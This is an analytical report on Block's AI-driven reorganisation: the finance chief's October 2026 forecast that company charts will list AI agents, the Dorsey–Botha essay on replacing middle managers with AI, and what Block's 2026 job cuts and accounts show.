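# Block's finance chief on AI agents in company org charts: the October 2026 remarks and the evidence for them

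## What Amrita Ahuja said in October 2026

Block, an American payments company, cut its workforce by 40% early in 2026 and reorganized its work around artificial intelligence. On 13 October 2026 its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told a conference that company charts, which now show units of people, will come to include AI agents, which are software that carries out work instead of only answering questions. Fortune, the business magazine that ran the conference, put her forecast under a headline that opened with tech companies' AI spending and their need to justify it. Her forecast and the headline's point about spending could each be true without the other.

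### The panel and the speaker

Ahuja spoke on a panel of four executives at Fortune's Most Powerful Women Summit in Santa Barbara, California. Sheryl Estrada, a senior writer at the magazine who covers finance chiefs, moderated. The other panelists were Shelagh Glaser, chief financial officer of Synopsys, which makes software for designing computer chips; Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder and president of the web infrastructure company Cloudflare; and Heather Zorn, a vice president at Amazon.

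Fortune published two accounts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, reported on the panel the same evening, and Estrada (2026), in *Block, Amazon, Synopsys and Cloudflare are rethinking how work gets done*, wrote about her own session two days later. Both quote a handful of Ahuja's sentences and summarise the rest, so the difference between her words and the reporters' summaries matters a good deal.

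Jack Dorsey, who also co-founded Twitter, started Block in 2009 under the name Square (Morgan, 2026, *Block CFO Defends Job Cuts Due to AI Adaptation*). Square is now one of Block's brands and sells payment terminals and software to shops and restaurants. Block also owns Cash App, a phone app for sending, spending and borrowing money, and Afterpay, which lets shoppers buy now and pay later. Ahuja is both chief financial officer and chief operating officer, so she is responsible for Block's accounts and part of its operations. Block's *Leading at Scale* (2025) also calls her Foundational Lead and lists the foundational teams as finance, legal, personnel, policy and communications. Her position is unusually close to both the company's spending on AI and the department that keeps its staff list.

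### Agents, charts and the human in the loop

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that takes actions towards a goal instead of only returning text. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice to a furniture shop. If the bookkeeper pasted it into a chatbot, she would get a summary and have to do the rest herself. An agent would open the email, match the invoice to the order, enter the amount in the books and prepare the payment. If the bookkeeper must approve the payment before it is sent, the shop has kept a human in the loop, which means a person must review or approve an AI system's work before it takes effect.

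Block has built software of this kind since early 2024. In its May 2026 shareholder letter, Block (2026) described its program goose as a harness that lets AI models "execute work across an enterprise". A harness is the ordinary software around a model that gives it files and tools and runs the commands it returns.

An org chart is a company's published diagram of its units, its roles and who reports to whom. On the furniture shop's org chart, the bookkeeper has a box beneath the owner, but the invoice agent and the spreadsheet have none. If the owner listed the agent, she would draw its box under the bookkeeper's, and the line between the two would show everyone in the shop who looks after the agent. A work chart starts from tasks instead. It would have "paying suppliers" as a heading, the steps underneath, and beside each step the person or agent that does it. Agents fit more easily into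 a work chart because every step must list who or what does it.

Ahuja's forecast was about org charts, so the number of agents companies use is weak evidence for or against it. A company could run hundreds of agents and list none of them on its chart, just as companies run thousands of computer programs without listing them.

### Her forecast

Ahuja told the panel that in the near future a company's published work chart "will have not only units, but agents". She said she had "already heard about a couple companies doing this". In the sentences Rogelberg quotes, she does not name those companies or say that Block's own chart lists agents. She does say "we're on the frontier", but "we" could mean Block or business in general. Her remark is therefore hearsay evidence that the practice exists, though she is well placed to hear about it.

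The term "work chart" is slightly uncertain. Ahuja may have chosen this newer term, or whoever transcribed the recording may have misheard "org chart", which sounds nearly the same and is the usual name for a diagram of "units" that a company publishes. She is making a forecast either way, but companies would have to do more to fulfill it if she meant the org chart, where each box has a place in the reporting lines.

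She went on to say that agents are "not too dissimilar to humans" in that they have to be developed over time. She said they need more context and information, and they need to understand their goals, which may change. For example, if the furniture shop agrees new payment terms with a supplier, someone has to tell the invoice agent, just as someone would have to tell a new bookkeeper. According to Rogelberg's summary, Ahuja expects employees to both train and deploy the agents.

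The comparison breaks down because an employer can't replace a bookkeeper's mind and keep the knowledge she has built up, whereas Block can replace an agent's model and keep what it has built around it. Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), which Ahuja signed with Dorsey, calls AI models "interchangeable" and says that when a better one comes out, Block can switch to it and improve all its tools the same day. Over time, Block mostly develops the harness, the company's data, and the permissions that determine what an agent may access. An agent could keep its place on the org chart while its model changed several times a year.

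Estrada quotes Ahuja as saying that "you absolutely need the human at the center". Ahuja said every function still needs people who build things, set goals and decide on strategy. She thinks companies can do without people whose job is to pass information along, or to check work before it reaches the actual reviewer. In the furniture shop, that would be an assistant who checks each invoice before the bookkeeper does. In a large company, it would include a fair number of coordinators and middle managers, and Block had removed layers of management along with the jobs it cut.

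Ahuja also said that about 15% of the changes to Block's code are now almost fully automated, with "only a human in the loop at the end for the final decision". That is in tension with putting the human at the centre, unless "center" means setting the goals and having the last word. If agents do the work and the people who checked it before the final review are gone, a lot depends on how carefully the final reviewer checks it.

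Ahuja had expressed similar views earlier in the year. In March, about a week after Block announced the cuts, she told Fortune (2026) that reorganising around AI was "absolutely where the world is headed", though the pace would depend on how readily each company experimented. On Block's August earnings call (Block, 2026), she said it had reorganised "to make intelligence the center" of the company. Her October remarks expressed the same view in a form that outsiders can check by seeing whether a company's org chart lists agents.

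Block also has a commercial interest in other companies adopting agents. In July it launched Buzz, a platform on which people and agents work together, and on the August call Dorsey said that Block intended to make money from it. In early November Block's business lead, Owen Jennings, said that the company would earn its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). By mid-November Block had a commercial version for other businesses called Builderlab, which 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) describes as a managed environment for people and agents built on Buzz. A company that lists many agents in its org chart is roughly the customer Builderlab needs. Ahuja may still be right, and Block's own use of these tools gives her first-hand knowledge that most forecasters lack, but Block's commercial interest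 is a reason to look for confirmation from companies that don't sell agent tools.

### The headline and the quotations

Fortune's full headline contains two statements and ends with "Block CFO says", so readers may attribute both to Ahuja. The first is that tech companies are overhauling their structures "to justify AI spending". Ahuja does not say this in any of the sentences that either reporter quotes directly.

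Rogelberg's article uses the verb "justify" once more, in a sentence summarising Ahuja's prediction that many of the changes "needed to justify all this spending" will be displaced jobs and new ways for employees to work with AI. Ahuja is predicting what form the changes will take, but the premise that companies need them to justify the spending is in the reporter's words. She may have said something closer to that premise on stage, in a passage that neither journalist quoted. Glaser and Zorn both talked about what AI costs and how to measure its return, and the headline may be based as much on their remarks as on hers.

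The closest Ahuja comes to it in Estrada's account, also in paraphrase, is the remark that much of the industry is still weighing the cost of AI against savings on personnel. She was describing how companies measure the return on AI, and she added that Block is working on a different measure, which it calls "timed customer value". Block wants to use it to trace a change in the code to a feature, then to something a customer does, and finally to the value of that action. A company whose only aim was to cover its AI bill with smaller payrolls would have little use for this measure, because it could compare the bill with the payroll savings.

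Ahuja had linked savings to the cost of AI more directly in the spring. At a *Wall Street Journal* event for finance chiefs on 24 March, less than four weeks after the job cuts, she said that Block could reinvest its productivity gains "into what the new shape of operating expenses looks like". Morgan quotes her list of what that meant: AI infrastructure, "the tokens" (the units in which AI companies bill for their models) and people who are "truly AI native". She described productivity gains that then pay for more AI, whereas in Fortune's headline companies spend on AI first and then reorganise to justify the spending. A company's costs could look much the same in either case, with less going to salaries and more to AI, so the motive is hard to infer from quotations alone.

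Fortune's headline credits Ahuja with more on money than her quoted words support, but on agents in org charts it is, if anything, too cautious. Fortune wrote in the headline that agents "could start appearing" there, in the browser tab title that they "could appear more", and in the photo caption that they "have begun to appear". Ahuja said that a couple of companies were already doing it, so the caption is the closest of the three to her remarks.

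### Two things called AI spending

Fortune's article conflates AI spending by businesses like Block with spending by large tech companies on AI and cloud computing. Rogelberg writes that as more companies invest in AI, spending should exceed $730 billion in 2026. That figure comes from a Reuters report of 7 October on tech companies that borrow to pay for AI and cloud computing. An earlier report, BNN Bloomberg's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* (2026), attributes more than $700 billion to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone. At the end of October, the four companies' own forecasts added up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

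This is capital expenditure, money spent on assets that last for years. Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) reports that most of it goes on equipment for AI data centres, and that Amazon plans to spend $200 billion and Alphabet and Microsoft $190 billion each. Of the four companies on the Santa Barbara panel, only Amazon belongs to this group.

Block spends far less than Amazon, and mostly on other things. In the twelve months to June 2026 it bought $176 million of property and equipment, according to Block's letter, and that covers everything from office fittings to servers. Amazon's budget for 2026 is more than a thousand times as large. Block's AI spending goes mainly to usage charges for running models that other companies have built. Suppliers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. When Ahuja speaks of investing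 in "AI infrastructure", she can also mean software. On the August call she counted Buzz as part of it.

The owner of a data centre has to pay for the building and the chips before an agent reads a single invoice, and loses that money if too few customers turn up. The furniture shop pays a small charge each time its agent runs, and can stop next month if the agent isn't worth the money. To justify its spending, then, Amazon has to find customers for computing power over many years, while Block has to show that its agents' work is worth more than the tokens they use. The two are connected, since fees from customers like Block help to pay for the data centres. But Block's job cuts cannot justify $730 billion of other companies' construction, and anyone explaining why companies reorganise has to specify which kind of spending those companies are supposed to be justifying.

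Fortune's claim that companies reorganise because of what AI costs them can be tested against company accounts, spending data and the reasons companies give for cutting jobs. To confirm Ahuja's claim that AI agents are becoming listed members of organisations, one would have to find companies that have put agents on their charts and learn what the listing changes for the people around those agents.

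## The theory behind Block's reorganisation

Block announced its job cuts on 26 February 2026. Less than five weeks later, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and Roelof Botha published an essay on how a company could do without most of its managers. *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* argues that companies have layers of managers mainly to pass information along, and that AI can now do this instead. Botha is a partner at Sequoia, the venture capital firm that published the essay, and sits on Block's board. People Matters' *Block co-founder Jack Dorsey envisions AI replacing middle management in future workplace* lists him as lead independent director, normally the person who leads the outside directors in overseeing management. In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast interview with both men, Botha said the board had fully supported the cuts. He is defending a decision he helped to make, so his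 support for the theory doesn't count as an outside opinion.

### Hierarchy as a way to pass on information

Dorsey and Botha's argument starts from the limit on how many people one leader can manage effectively, which they put at between three and eight. This number is called the span of control. A company with more people than that has to put managers under other managers, and each added layer slows the information going up and the decisions coming down. Narrower spans give managers more time for each person but add layers.

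Suppose an engineer who works on loans can't finish a feature until the payments team changes something. She tells her manager, who tells the head of lending, who tells the head of payments, who asks a manager there, who finds the right engineer. Relaying the message takes up four people's time, and any of them may shorten, soften or delay it.

Dorsey and Botha trace this arrangement from the Roman army through the Prussian general staff, whose officers planned and processed information instead of fighting, to the American railways. In the mid-1850s, Daniel McCallum of the New York and Erie Railroad had thousands of workers along more than 500 miles of track, and trains were colliding. He drew what they call the world's first org chart. By their account, the org chart, which Ahuja expects to change, began as a way to get information to the right person in time.

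Two of the four spans in their Roman example are above the limit of eight. Eight soldiers served under one leader, ten such groups made a century, six centuries made a cohort and ten cohorts made a legion. Some modern spans are far wider, such as the 50 employees to each manager on Meta's AI team, according to *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026). Narrower spans do require more layers, but the limit seems to depend on the work and on what a company expects its managers to do.

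Block's staff work remotely, so most of what they do leaves a record: messages, code, documents, recordings of meetings. An AI system can now read all of it and keep an up-to-date account of what people are building, what is holding them up and where the money is going. The engineer would ask the system about her feature and learn who in payments could help. Dorsey told Sequoia's interviewer that directors, who now get slides once a quarter, could question the system whenever they liked. He and Botha contrast this with giving every employee an AI assistant, which they think makes the old structure work slightly better without changing it.

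### A loan the restaurant didn't ask for

The essay's main example is a restaurant running short of cash ahead of a seasonal dip. Block offers it a short-term loan before the owner has looked for one. The offer uses four parts of the design.

Block can spot the shortage because the restaurant takes payments through Square. It uses these transactions to build what Dorsey and Botha call a customer world model, a continually updated picture of each customer's finances. (The record of Block's own work that the engineer consulted is its counterpart, the company world model.) The money comes from what they call capabilities, which are basic services such as lending, payments and card issuing. These have no screens of their own, and an intelligence layer can combine them in different ways. Here it takes a loan from the lending capability, uses the payments capability to adjust the repayment schedule,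 and sends the offer. The owner sees the offer in an interface, in this case presumably Square.

In most companies a product manager would first have had to think of seasonal loans for restaurants and put them on the roadmap, the list of what the company plans to build, but in this example nobody has to. If the restaurant had needed something that Block couldn't assemble from its capabilities, the failed attempt would have gone on the roadmap.

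The example is attractive but depends on the least finished part of the design. Dorsey told Sequoia's interviewer that getting the world models to identify causes and make predictions was still "very much a research bet", though he expects it to pay off. Transactions also record what people did but not why. A restaurant's takings can fall because its regulars are on holiday or because the owner is winding the business down, and in the second case a loan could harm her. In *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, the blogger carlotorniai raises the more general worry that a system that optimises for transactions may do so at the expense of whatever they leave out.

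The example also has little to do with middle managers, because it shows how Block might operate with fewer people deciding which products to build. The essay bases its case against hierarchy on the company world model but gives no worked example of that model.

### The three roles

Dorsey and Botha reduce the jobs at Block to three kinds. Individual contributors build and run the system, and Dorsey counts salespeople and designers among them as well as engineers. Directly responsible individuals each take charge of one problem that involves several teams. For example, one might have 90 days to stop a group of merchants from leaving, with full authority to take people from the lending, world model and interface teams. Player-coaches replace managers. They still write code or design screens while training the people around them.

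Block had only partly made this change when Dorsey gave the interview. He told Sequoia's interviewer that contributors and responsible individuals still reported to player-coaches, but that in future he wants coaching to be an assignment with no reporting line. Until then, a player-coach is a manager who also does other work. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has adopted the title too, replacing managers with "player-coaches" in May, according to a headline on Fortune's *Block* page.

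Dorsey has seen rank survive the removal of job titles before. About a year after founding Square, he abolished them and made everyone the "lead" of something. He told Sequoia's interviewer that the more words followed "lead", the lower the person probably ranked in the company; Ahuja's title, Foundational Lead, has no words after "lead".

### How many managers 6,000 people need

Block kept about 6,000 people. If every manager has the same span *s*, and there are *L* layers of managers including the chief executive, the company can have up to 1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*ᴸ people. With a span of six, four layers allow 1,555 people and five allow 9,331, so Block would need five. Everyone except Dorsey needs a manager, so it would also need 5,999 ÷ 6, or about 1,000, managers. With a span of 15, three layers allow 3,616 people and four allow 54,241, so Block would need four layers and about 400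 managers.

| Span of control | Managers needed | Layers of managers, including the chief executive | People between the chief executive and the furthest employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 667 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | 400 | 4 | 3 |
| 18 | 334 | 3 | 2 |

Increasing each manager's direct reports from six to 15 removes 600 managers but only one layer of management. This fits poorly with a theory about speed, because by the theory's own measure the change saves little time, though it saves a lot in salaries.

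Dorsey told Sequoia's interviewer that there were probably at most five people between him and anyone else at Block, and that he wanted two or three by the end of the year. With three, each manager would need about nine direct reports, just above the essay's limit, and with two, each would need about 18, more than twice the limit. He may have been counting himself, since he also mentioned an earlier cap of four layers below him, and the spans would then have to be wider still. Ideally, he said, all 6,000 people would report to him, though he admitted that this sounds "somewhat ridiculous" to anyone used to the old structure.

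Spans like these leave little time for each person. In a 40-hour week, a manager with six people and no other duties has almost seven hours for each of them. A player-coach with 18 people who spends half the week on his own work has just over one hour for each. Dorsey and Botha would answer that managers used to spend their days in status meetings and negotiations over priorities, and that the world model makes these unnecessary. That could well be true of some managers, but the essay gives no figures on how Block's managers spent their time.

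### Where the agents go

Rogelberg reported that Ahuja described charts that list agents as well as units. The essay describes something closer to a circle, with one shared system in the middle, people around the edge and no boxes for agents. The people handle whatever the system can't sense or shouldn't decide alone, such as ethical questions and unprecedented situations.

The two accounts are compatible if the system in the middle supplies information and agents at the edge do the work. Dorsey expects contributors to have enough agents of their own for one person to do what once took a team of ten. Ahuja said that agents need context, which a company world model is meant to supply. Builderlab, Block's product for other businesses, works similarly. *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* (Faye, 2026) describes agents with names, avatars and personalities that work in a shared space beside people,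 who can audit them. An org chart could easily list such an agent under the contributor who directs it.

The two executives' views of the org chart itself are harder to reconcile. In Dorsey's ideal company the chart has one name above 5,999 others, and adding each person's agents underneath would restore a second layer. Ahuja's forecast only matters if people still use the chart to find out who does what. Her version has the clear advantage that each agent on the chart has a person above it who can answer for it, while the essay puts nobody in particular above the shared system. carlotorniai asks who would audit that system's priorities if they drifted, and how a responsible individual could challenge its recommendations with no formal route to someone more senior.

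Paul Cheek, a professor at MIT, has proposed a third design, which replaces reporting lines with a map of which employees and agents have access to which systems, who can spend from which budgets, and whom to consult on which projects (Stoller, 2026, *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like*). The furniture shop's map might show that the invoice agent can read the inbox and the order book, can pay up to $500 from the supplies budget, and must consult the bookkeeper about new suppliers. The map would change whenever the shop added or retired an agent, or when an agent built another one.

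This is more useful in at least one respect than a box marked "invoice agent" under the bookkeeper's name, which doesn't show whether the agent could empty the bank account. But Cheek told Stoller that he hadn't yet found a company with such a chart, and so far there is only a prototype he made with AI. He is also keener than Ahuja to take people out of decisions. His new book, according to MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, argues that companies fall behind their competitors if they keep people in decisions that AI could handle more efficiently. A company that took this advice would have an even greater need for an accurate map of spending authority, because fewer people would be checking each payment.

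### What else managers do

Managers also judge people's work, train them, settle their disputes and answer for the results. Dorsey and Botha assign training to player-coaches and responsibility for results to responsible individuals, but they offer much less for settling disputes. Suppose one responsible individual has 90 days to stop restaurants leaving Square, another has 90 days to improve lending in Cash App, and both want the same five engineers. Each has full authority to take them. Both can get the same accurate facts from the world model and still want the same engineers. Somebody with authority over both has to choose, and without a middle layer that person is Dorsey or one of his deputies.

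Before the essay appeared, the management scholars Nicolai Foss of Copenhagen Business School and Peter Klein of Baylor University had argued in *Rethinking Hierarchy* (2023) that, under the right conditions, hierarchy is the best way to handle problems of both coordination and cooperation. Roughly, coordination fails when people don't know what others are doing, and cooperation fails when they know but want different things. A world model could plausibly help a great deal with coordination, but it is much less clear whether it would help with cooperation, or provide the predictability and accountability that Foss and Klein also attribute to hierarchy.

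Scholars disagree about whether a company needs bosses. The 2022 book *Why Managers Matter* examines some 50 years of designs for companies without them, and *Can bossless management work?*, in strategy+business, sums up the book's verdict as "nonsense". In *BOOK REVIEW*, Robledo, a business professor at the University of the Balearic Islands, finds the book one-sided and full of inaccuracies. He cites the argument that self-managed organisations may involve more management than ordinary ones because no manager has the last word, so his side also assumes that somebody does the managing. Murat Tarakci of the Rotterdam School of Management and his colleagues reviewed the research on middle managers and, according to IEDP, concluded that the role is changing but will remain.

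Botha has a partial answer to the problem of cooperation. He told Sequoia's interviewer that in many companies people jockey for position, and whoever pounds the table hardest gets a product approved. He compared Block's design to Adam Smith's account of markets, in which self-interested people arrive at good outcomes if they have the right signals. With the same facts in front of everyone, customer demand would determine what to build. This would settle some disputes, but not those over work that takes five years to show results, or over a risk that one team takes when another has to deal with the consequences.

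The interviewer, Brian Halligan, who used to run the software company HubSpot, suggested that in such a company the AI makes most of the decisions. Dorsey and Botha both disagreed with him. Dorsey said the AI would give people more context for their decisions, and that ideally customers would make most of those decisions through what they ask for. Botha said "the management team or the inner core" would help to set what the company optimises for, such as growth or gross profit per employee. This makes the design more believable but also less radical, since an inner core that sets everyone's goals is still a hierarchy, though a short one.

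### Earlier attempts

Dorsey and Botha list several companies that tried to loosen their hierarchies. Spotify organised its staff into small teams with mixed skills, then moved back towards conventional management as it grew. Zappos adopted Holacracy, a system that abolishes management titles, and lost many of its staff. Valve, which has no formal hierarchy, found its model hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. They argue that these efforts faltered because the companies had no technology powerful enough to relay information in place of managers.

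But these companies would have run into much the same trouble if managers mattered mainly because they settle disputes and answer for results, so the three cases don't favour either explanation. Halligan's experience, which he described in Sequoia's interview, is slight evidence against the essay's argument. About four years into building HubSpot, he eliminated org charts and titles, and after nine months he brought them back. He blames the lack of an intelligent system, but he remembers that "everyone lost their mind" and that his staff didn't like the idea. That sounds more like people unsure of their standing than people short of information. carlotorniai makes a similar point, that hierarchy also gives people predictability, status and a way to advance.

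Block is an unusually favourable place for the experiment because it works remotely, its products are digital, and it sees both sides of many payments. carlotorniai doubts that the design would carry over to a company of 70,000 people, to a factory where a technician hears a bearing failing before any sensor detects it, or to countries such as Germany, where employers must consult works councils before they reorganise. When Sequoia's interviewer asked whether it would suit companies with weaker data, Dorsey said it probably would if the business understood something about people deeply. Botha added, "we don't have it all figured out". By August, Dorsey was saying that other businesses could replicate the strategy and that Block was shipping products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

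Some of any gain in speed at Block may come from a reorganisation that Dorsey began well before he had this theory, rather than from AI. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 he told staff he would remove the "business unit silos" and organise everyone by function, such as engineering, design or sales, to fix problems with "collaboration, craft and flexibility". He later told Sequoia's interviewer that he had delegated far too much to separate chief executives for Square and Cash App, and that the result was a mess.

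Dorsey and Botha wrote that parts of the design "will likely break before they work". An argument published at that stage can show that a design is coherent and which companies it might suit, but a coherent design can still fail, as Holacracy did. Block's rising profit forecasts since then, the third in a row by November according to Faye, don't show whether the design works either, because Cash App's customers could have produced them under any org chart. Evidence about the theory itself would have to come from the chart. If managers mainly carried information, Block should be able to get down to two people between Dorsey and everyone else without disputes piling up for him to settle. If they mainly made decisions and answered for results, the player-coaches will still have people reporting to them in a few years, and some will be coaching other player-coaches.

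## Block's job cuts and what its accounts show

### The February cuts

Block was growing quickly when it decided to cut its staff. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the product, rose 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion. Growth increased from 9% in the first quarter to 24% in the last. Dorsey reported these results on 26 February in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), where he also said the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000.

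His main reason was that AI tools have changed how people can build and run a company. He wrote that a much smaller team using Block's tools "can do more and do it better", and that most companies were late to see this. He expected the majority to make similar changes within a year, and wanted Block to act before it had to. According to Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026), he had considered cutting jobs gradually, but told staff that repeated rounds of cuts would destroy morale and the trust of customers and shareholders.

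Ahuja described a slower process. Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, quotes her calling it "a two-year journey" and reports that top executives set no percentage to cut. Leaders across the company drew up their own plans, which had to keep Block's platforms reliable, its compliance and risk controls strong and its product plans achievable. Morgan reports from Ahuja's March appearance that the deepest cuts fell on the groups closest to software development, where agents had the most uses, and the lightest on those closest to regulation and infrastructure.

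Even without a percentage, Block may have had a headcount in mind. Payment Expert reports that Block was aiming for more than $2 million of gross profit per employee, and the company forecast gross profit of $12.20 billion for 2026. Dividing that forecast by $2 million gives 6,100 people, almost exactly the number who stayed. If Block set the $2 million figure first, the leaders in effect had a headcount target, but Block may have worked it out after the departments had made their plans.

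Employees who lost their jobs received 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year at Block, six months of healthcare, $5,000 and their work devices, with some differences outside the United States. Their stock awards also kept vesting until the end of May. 商傳媒 puts the cost of the restructuring at about $495 million, or roughly $120,000 for each person who left. Ahuja acknowledged to Estrada that those who stayed would have more work in the near term.

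Block's shares opened at $63.09 the day after it announced the cuts, 15% above their previous close, but a month later they were at $55.66, within about a dollar of that close. Morgan adds that they had lost over 73% in five years, which gave Dorsey a reason to please shareholders whatever he thought of AI. The shares later recovered, reaching $87.63 on 4 November, the day after Block's third-quarter results, according to SmartArena's *Block: výsledky za 3. štvrťrok 2026*. These price changes are weak evidence about AI, because shareholders in a growing company would probably welcome 4,000 fewer salaries whether or not software was doing the work, and Block had also raised its profit forecast on the evening it announced the cuts.

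### Gross profit per employee

Ahuja's main evidence that AI made the cuts possible is gross profit per employee, which is a year's gross profit divided by the number of staff. If the furniture shop has three employees and makes a gross profit of $300,000 a year, its gross profit per employee is $100,000.

Ahuja told Estrada that Block made about $500,000 in gross profit per employee in 2019, and that the figure barely changed while the company grew from a few thousand people to around 13,000. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's forecasts implied about $2 million for 2026. According to Payment Expert, however, Dorsey said the figure stayed around $500,000 from 2019 to 2024. Ahuja's version fits the accounts better, because Block made about $8.9 billion in gross profit in 2024, which would have required nearly 18,000 employees at $500,000 each.

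The last step, from $1 million to $2 million, looks like a sudden leap in productivity, but most of it follows from the cuts themselves. If *G* is gross profit and *N* is the number of staff, the change from 2025 to 2026 is

(*G*₂₀₂₆ ÷ *G*₂₀₂₅) × (*N*₂₀₂₅ ÷ *N*₂₀₂₆) = 1.18 × 1.67 ≈ 1.97

The 1.18 is the 18% growth in gross profit that Block forecast in February. The 1.67 is 10,000 divided by 6,000.

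| Case | Gross profit | Staff | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.36 billion | 10,000 | $1.04 million |
| 2026 forecast, staff unchanged | $12.20 billion | 10,000 | $1.22 million |
| 2025 gross profit, staff cut | $10.36 billion | 6,000 | $1.73 million |
| 2026 forecast, staff cut | $12.20 billion | 6,000 | $2.03 million |

Block would have reached about $1.2 million through growth alone and $1.7 million through the job cuts alone. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to split a product into shares, the cuts account for about three-quarters of the doubling.

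The $2 million figure is also slightly high, because it divides a full year's gross profit by the number of staff who remained after February. Counting 10,000 people for two months and 6,000 for ten gives an average of about 6,700, or about $1.8 million in gross profit per person.

Any company can raise its gross profit per employee immediately by dismissing people. It is harder to keep gross profit growing afterwards, and Block's record on this is good. Before the cuts, it told investors to expect gross profit to grow 17% in 2026. It raised that forecast to 18% in February, and by November it expected growth of 22%, to $12.63 billion, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). If the 4,000 people had been essential to this year's sales, the forecasts should have fallen.

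That is decent evidence that Block could manage without them for eight months, but much weaker evidence about why. AI may have taken over their work, Block may not have needed all of them in the first place, or the people who stayed may be working harder, as Ahuja said they would. Sales also lag behind the work that produces them. In its first-quarter letter, included in *Form 8-K* (2026), Block credits new business at Square to its spending on sales staff throughout 2025. Some of what Block earned in 2026 came from products and customers that its former employees had helped bring in.

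Gross profit per employee also leaves out the cost of AI, a weakness that matters for Fortune's headline. Suppose the furniture shop's owner replaces one of her three employees, who earned $50,000 a year, with agents that cost $60,000 a year. Gross profit is still $300,000, because neither wages nor the agents' fees count against it here. Gross profit per employee therefore rises from $100,000 to $150,000, even though the owner is $10,000 a year worse off. To judge whether its AI spending is worthwhile, a company has to look at its profit after operating costs.

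Estrada (2026), in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*, adds that market conditions, new products and ordinary cost control also affect the figure. New products have a large effect on it at Block.

### Over-hiring or AI?

Many people suspected that Block was correcting its past over-hiring and attributing the cuts to AI. According to *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026), technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and a January report by the consultancy Oxford Economics found that many job cuts that chief executives attributed to AI were the result of past over-hiring.

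The day after the announcement, Dorsey conceded on X that Block had over-hired during the pandemic because he had "incorrectly built 2 separate company structures", one for Square and one for Cash App. But he said that he had corrected this in 2024, and that critics who blamed over-hiring alone were overlooking how much more complicated Block had become as it moved into lending, banking and buy now, pay later. Ahuja told Estrada, "I don't think this is about bloat," and answered those who did with "Look at the data", by which she meant gross profit per employee.

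Her data can be read either way. Gross profit per employee stayed at $500,000 while Block grew to 13,000 people, so Block wasn't becoming less efficient. But a payments company should become more efficient as it grows, because software that serves two million shops doesn't take twice as many engineers as software that serves one million. The flat figure could therefore mean that Block was hiring people it didn't need and that years of rapid growth hid this.

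The timing of the later rise in gross profit per employee doesn't settle its cause either. Block began building its agent software in early 2024, and in July of that year Dorsey merged the separate structures that he blames for the over-hiring. Both could have raised the figure from then on. From 2024 to 2025 it rose by a third while gross profit grew 17%, so staff numbers must already have been falling, by roughly 12%. At its investor day in November 2025, three months before the cuts, Block (2025) gave shareholders an explanation that doesn't depend on AI. It said that organising the company by function had been "a key driver" of its progress since 2022, and that it expected to find further efficiencies.

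Two things favour Ahuja's side. The first is where she says the cuts fell. If AI agents were replacing work, the largest cuts should be among people who write software, because agents were most useful there. Block's accounts are broadly consistent with what she says. In the second quarter of 2026, product development costs were 16% lower than a year earlier, while sales and marketing costs were 21% higher. General and administrative costs, excluding legal charges and other one-off items, rose 4%.

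The other is the date, because Block's pandemic hiring was several years old by February 2026, and a company that only wanted to undo it could have done so much earlier. AI, however, had recently improved. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that its effects on jobs had been "quite ambiguous" in 2025 but that its capabilities had advanced rapidly in the previous few months. Ahuja's own productivity figure, a 40% rise in code produced per engineer, covers the period since September 2025.

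Still, companies often keep surplus staff for years until something prompts them to cut jobs, and citing AI is more flattering to a chief executive than admitting a mistake. The two explanations also overlap, because a tool that lets four engineers do the work of five adds to any existing surplus. Dorsey's admission establishes that there was some over-hiring. Probably only Block's managers could say how many of the 4,000 jobs it accounts for, and they may disagree.

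### Results since the cuts

Block's preferred measure of profit is adjusted operating income, which is gross profit minus operating costs such as pay, marketing and unpaid loans. It leaves out restructuring costs, legal charges and some accounting costs of past acquisitions. In the third quarter of 2026, adjusted operating income rose 92% from a year earlier to $923 million, while gross profit rose 22% to $3.24 billion, according to 品傳媒, which cites Block's letter to shareholders.

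The table below combines Block's letters, reports on its third quarter, and quarterly development costs from Google's finance pages. The $1.04 billion in development costs for early 2026 includes severance.

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Adjusted operating income | Product development costs | New consumer lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $2.66 billion | 18% | $480 million | $711 million | $13.6 billion |
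| Q4 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% | $588 million | $711 million | $18.5 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $2.91 billion | 27% | $728 million | $1.04 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | $864 million | $609 million | $18.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% | $923 million | $636 million | $19 billion |

Growth in Block's gross profit was speeding up before the cuts, peaked in the quarter when Block made them, and has slowed slightly since. Each quarter is now compared with a stronger one a year earlier, so the slowdown isn't a sign of failure. But the figures don't yet show that smaller teams with AI have made Block grow faster.

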